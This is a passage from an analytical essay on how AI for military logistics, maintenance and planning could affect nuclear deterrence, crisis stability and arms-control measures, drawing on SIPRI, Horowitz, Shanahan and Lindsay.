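The Russian evidence mostly concerns weapons and command. According to the Chinese survey, Russia has introduced Svod, a system that combines data from drones, satellites and other sources on a shared map for front-line commanders. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of 2024 puts more emphasis on air and space attacks, including by drones, as a reason to use nuclear weapons. SIPRI connects this change with Ukrainian drone raids, some of which hit bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Support AI could affect such attacks only indirectly, by making more aircraft or drones available.

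In 2024 India published a framework for judging whether military AI is trustworthy, Mishra and colleagues report. That year it also deployed Akashteer, an AI-powered air-defence network, before fully writing the procedures for its use, according to Kreps (2025) in *AI on the Frontline*. If India deployed logistics software before fully writing its procedures, Pakistan could not learn from published doctrine how India meant to use it. Pakistan already had a similar problem with India's doctrine of rapid attack.

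None of this establishes what either government thinks of support AI.

### Support systems that serve nuclear forces

Entanglement between nuclear and conventional forces can make a conventional attack look like a nuclear one. Russia's Iskander launchers fire both nuclear and conventional missiles, and American early-warning satellites watch for both kinds of attack. SIPRI also counts shared support systems as a form of entanglement.

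Yu and Wei report that China's logistics force moved a whole unit of the Rocket Force, which operates the country's land-based missiles, and found a faster way to load its oversized equipment. They don't say whether the unit has nuclear weapons. The heads of U.S. Strategic Command and Transportation Command have said publicly that AI helps them draw up plans together.

American doctrine makes the connection explicit. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, explains that it divides nuclear command and control into five functions:

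- force management, which includes the maintenance and logistic support of nuclear forces
- planning
- situation monitoring
- decision-making
- force direction, which means carrying out the decisions

Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. But the Air Force expects to use AI in maintaining the nuclear-capable B-52. Under the doctrine's definition, that software would serve a function of nuclear command and control, although it would have nothing to do with a launch decision. A foreign analyst who read the doctrine literally could conclude that the United States had put AI into nuclear command and control, even though Americans think they are keeping it out.

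Suppose that, during a conventional war, a government puts the chance of an imminent nuclear strike at 2 percent, then discovers a cyberattack on the network that supplies its nuclear forces. Suppose also that such an attack would precede 80 percent of nuclear strikes. If the nuclear forces have their own network, which an enemy not planning a nuclear strike would attack only 10 percent of the time, the government's estimate should rise to about 14 percent. If they share a network with the rest of the military, which such an enemy would attack 70 percent of the time, the estimate should rise only to about 2.3 percent.

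When nuclear forces share support systems with other forces, an attack on those systems is a less reliable warning, and a calm government would be less alarmed by it. But the nuclear forces would still lose their spare parts and transport, and their commanders might fear that they could soon no longer retaliate, whatever the enemy intended. Support AI adds to this danger when it moves records from many separate offices onto one platform, because a single attack then reaches all of them.

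### Whether faster software leaves leaders more time

Chernavskikh and Palayer worry in their SIPRI paper that AI will leave leaders less time to decide. They distinguish software that describes a situation, software that predicts what will happen and software that recommends an action. Support AI includes all three kinds, for example Transportation Command's daily summary, a spare-parts forecast and a drafted course of action. Even a summary can push a reader towards escalation, depending on its layout and wording.

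Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that speed can also help stability, because leaders have longer to think before a missile lands if software recognizes the launch sooner. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, also doubts that armed forces would hand dangerous decisions to untested software, since they want systems that work and that they can control.

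The SIPRI researchers accept that the risk depends on how a state keeps its nuclear weapons. Russia and the United States can launch within minutes of a warning. China and India usually store warheads apart from their deployed launchers in peacetime, so they would take longer to act on a mistake. Bringing warheads and launchers together is a transport job, so better logistics software could shorten the delay that makes these two arsenals less dangerous in a crisis. But tight security around warheads probably slows the job more than scheduling does.

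The researchers also warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it. Horowitz describes experiments in which people did a monitoring task with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events it did not flag and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. In 2003, American crews of the Patriot air-defence system shot down friendly aircraft partly because they trusted the system's identification of them.

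People can resist such errors. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a computer's warning of an American missile attack was false, and reported a malfunction. But an officer has less reason to question a forecast that a base has enough fuel than a warning of nuclear attack.

SIPRI's paper uses Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay's distinction between puzzles, which AI solves well by making sense of data, and mysteries, such as an opponent's intentions. Most support AI works on puzzles, such as when an engine will fail. But faster maintenance in one state leaves its neighbour's analysts with more mysteries, such as whether full hangars mean war.

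### When belief and performance diverge

Horowitz thinks the evidence does not yet allow even a weak empirical claim about AI and strategic stability. Instead, he offers a model of how trust in a technology changes:

1. Early on, people expect too much of the technology and trust it when they should not.
2. After disappointments, they trust it too little, even as it improves.
3. With experience, their expectations come to match what it can do.

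The second stage has a precedent in the American Civil War. Leading Union generals distrusted repeating rifles even though the rifles already worked well, and their army probably fought worse as a result.

Horowitz applies the model mainly to a government's trust in its own systems. For crisis stability, the rival's beliefs also matter, and the two kinds of error have different effects. In the earlier example of Fearon's condition, A has a 0.60 chance of winning if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does, and war costs each side 0.1. Suppose A's new software changes nothing, but A believes it has raised its chance of winning with a first strike to 0.66. A now demands at least 0.56 of what they dispute, while B, whose estimate has not changed, will concede at most 0.55. Because of A's overconfidence, there is no longer a division that both would accept.

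If only B is wrong, the result depends on what B believes. If B thinks the software helps A recover from attack, and so puts A's chance after a first strike by B at 0.50, B will let A hold up to 0.60 and become more cautious. If B thinks the software helps A attack, it may expect an attack and act on weaker evidence. Announcing how well a force can repair itself therefore seems safer than announcing how fast it can strike.

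The main difficulty with Horowitz's model is that nobody can tell which stage they are in without knowing how well the technology actually performs, and the Army does not know this even for its own predictive maintenance. Governments also adopt many tools at once, and may trust a parts forecast too little and a planning assistant too much.

### Where AI works best

Lindsay argued in 2023 that AI suits routine administrative work better than fighting. AI predicts well when it has plenty of reliable data and people agree on what they want. An office that orders spare parts often has years of records and a clear idea of success. In war, the enemy hides or falsifies data, and commanders may disagree about aims.

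If Lindsay is right, armed forces should expect AI's most dependable gains in support work, even though weapons attract more attention. Ignoring support AI would then be a mistake, but his argument also suggests that change will come through slow administrative reform, not a sudden shift in power. The CSET researchers found that scattered records were a bigger obstacle than software, which fits this view.

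Software wrote better battle plans than people did in the DASH trials, but the best tool worked from data its makers had already put in order. Those conditions are close to the ones Lindsay says AI needs, so the trials may count against him less than they seem to.

The stronger objection is that military logistics stops being routine once an enemy attacks it. Software that works well only until the first missiles land would help a force prepare an attack more than recover from one. Suppose it raises A's chance of winning by 0.04 if A strikes first, but by only 0.02 if B does, because damaged networks halve its value. The first-strike advantage then grows from 0.15 to 0.17. Some peaceful divisions remain, but A now wants a share of at least 0.54 and holds only 0.52.

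Armed forces could reduce this difference by practising with their networks down and part of their data missing. These exercises would also show whether support AI really helps forces recover, which the argument that it is stabilizing depends on.

### Confidence in retaliation

Horowitz expects the effect of AI to depend mostly on whether governments trust their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Governments that trust it have little reason to take risks with AI in their nuclear forces, but those that don't, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may be tempted to automate. Autocrats may also want automation because it could reduce their dependence on soldiers who might disobey.

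SIPRI cites the political scientist Benjamin Zala, who has written on AI and first-strike incentives, among others for the concern that conventional weapons could threaten nuclear forces. If AI helps a state find its rival's mobile missile launchers and submarines, the rival may want to use its weapons before losing them. SIPRI also follows Zala in arguing that AI can undermine human judgement by shaping the intelligence people receive, even when no one is removed from the decision.

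Horowitz gives reasons to doubt that AI will soon expose mobile launchers and submarines. A launcher can move between the moment a sensor finds it and the moment a missile arrives, and an attacker would have to hit all the launchers at once. Tracking submarines would take very large numbers of sensors, with better batteries and electronics than exist now. SIPRI agrees that large and varied arsenals will probably survive, but thinks smaller ones may not.

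Maintenance software can keep more of the aircraft that would attack launchers and submarines ready to fly, though it doesn't find those targets. It can also protect a state's ability to retaliate after a first strike. If a state has four missile submarines, each at sea half the time at random, the chance that none is at sea is about 6 percent. If better maintenance raises each submarine's share of time at sea to 60 percent, that chance falls below 3 percent. Navies schedule patrols to avoid such gaps, so the real benefit would be smaller, but it would still strengthen the forces that let a state wait safely instead of striking first.

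A secure second-strike capability also does not rule out a conventional attack on a territory without nuclear weapons, such as Taiwan. A government might exploit faster logistics in such an attack because it did not expect a nuclear war.

### Agreements that might cover support software

Mishra and colleagues found no global agreement on military AI in 2025, only non-binding frameworks. These frameworks and the main proposals contain little about logistics.

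| Agreement or proposal | What it covers | Effect on support software |
|---|---|---|
| Statement by Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI, endorsed by 60 countries | Norms for responsible military use | Applies in principle, but states need not report what they have |
| UN principles on lethal autonomous weapons, 2019 | Weapons that choose and attack targets | None |
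| Autonomous incidents agreement, proposed by Horowitz | Accidents and misunderstandings involving autonomous systems | Perhaps driverless trucks and supply drones |
| Hotlines and notification, suggested by SIPRI | Risks from decision support systems and autonomous weapons | Possibly planning tools |

Even the nuclear commitments are weaker than they appear. According to Shanahan, the original draft of the Political Declaration called for human control over actions critical to nuclear decisions, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. He proposes that American leaders require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. Disclosure would tell a president what had shaped the advice, but it would not reassure foreign governments, because they would never see it.

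Horowitz describes four kinds of confidence-building measure, a Cold War term for steps that reduce the risk of unintended war. Governments can share information, admit inspectors or observers, agree on rules for encounters between their forces, or limit readiness and operations. The first two work badly for software. An inspector can count the tanks in a depot and recount them a month later, but a government can copy or update a program overnight. Horowitz notes that outsiders cannot directly observe how autonomous a system is. They also cannot directly observe how much a maintenance tool contributes to a squadron.

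Sharing details of how a system works may also help a rival improve its own. Horowitz thinks the easiest measures would improve safety without improving capability, although he admits it is unclear how this would work for AI. For support software, one candidate is a shared method for detecting false supply data, since neither side gains if the other goes to war over a corrupted fuel report. Another is a promise to keep the supply and maintenance data of nuclear forces on a separate network. The promise would be hard to verify, and keeping it would mean giving up some of the efficiency of a single platform.

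Limits on readiness avoid the problem of inspecting software because they apply to what the force does. Two neighbours could agree to give notice whenever more than 75 of the 100 aircraft at certain bases are ready to fly, regardless of whether software or extra mechanics made them ready. In the earlier maintenance example, the agreement would not require notice when faster repairs raised the number from 62 to 71, but it would when a commander postponed inspections for a particular date and reached 77.

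The neighbours would still need a way to check such a limit. Satellite images show how many aircraft are parked but not which ones work, so the neighbours would have to allow visits or rely on counting flights. They would also have to renegotiate the threshold as the software improved, or a force that was simply well maintained would be giving notice every day.
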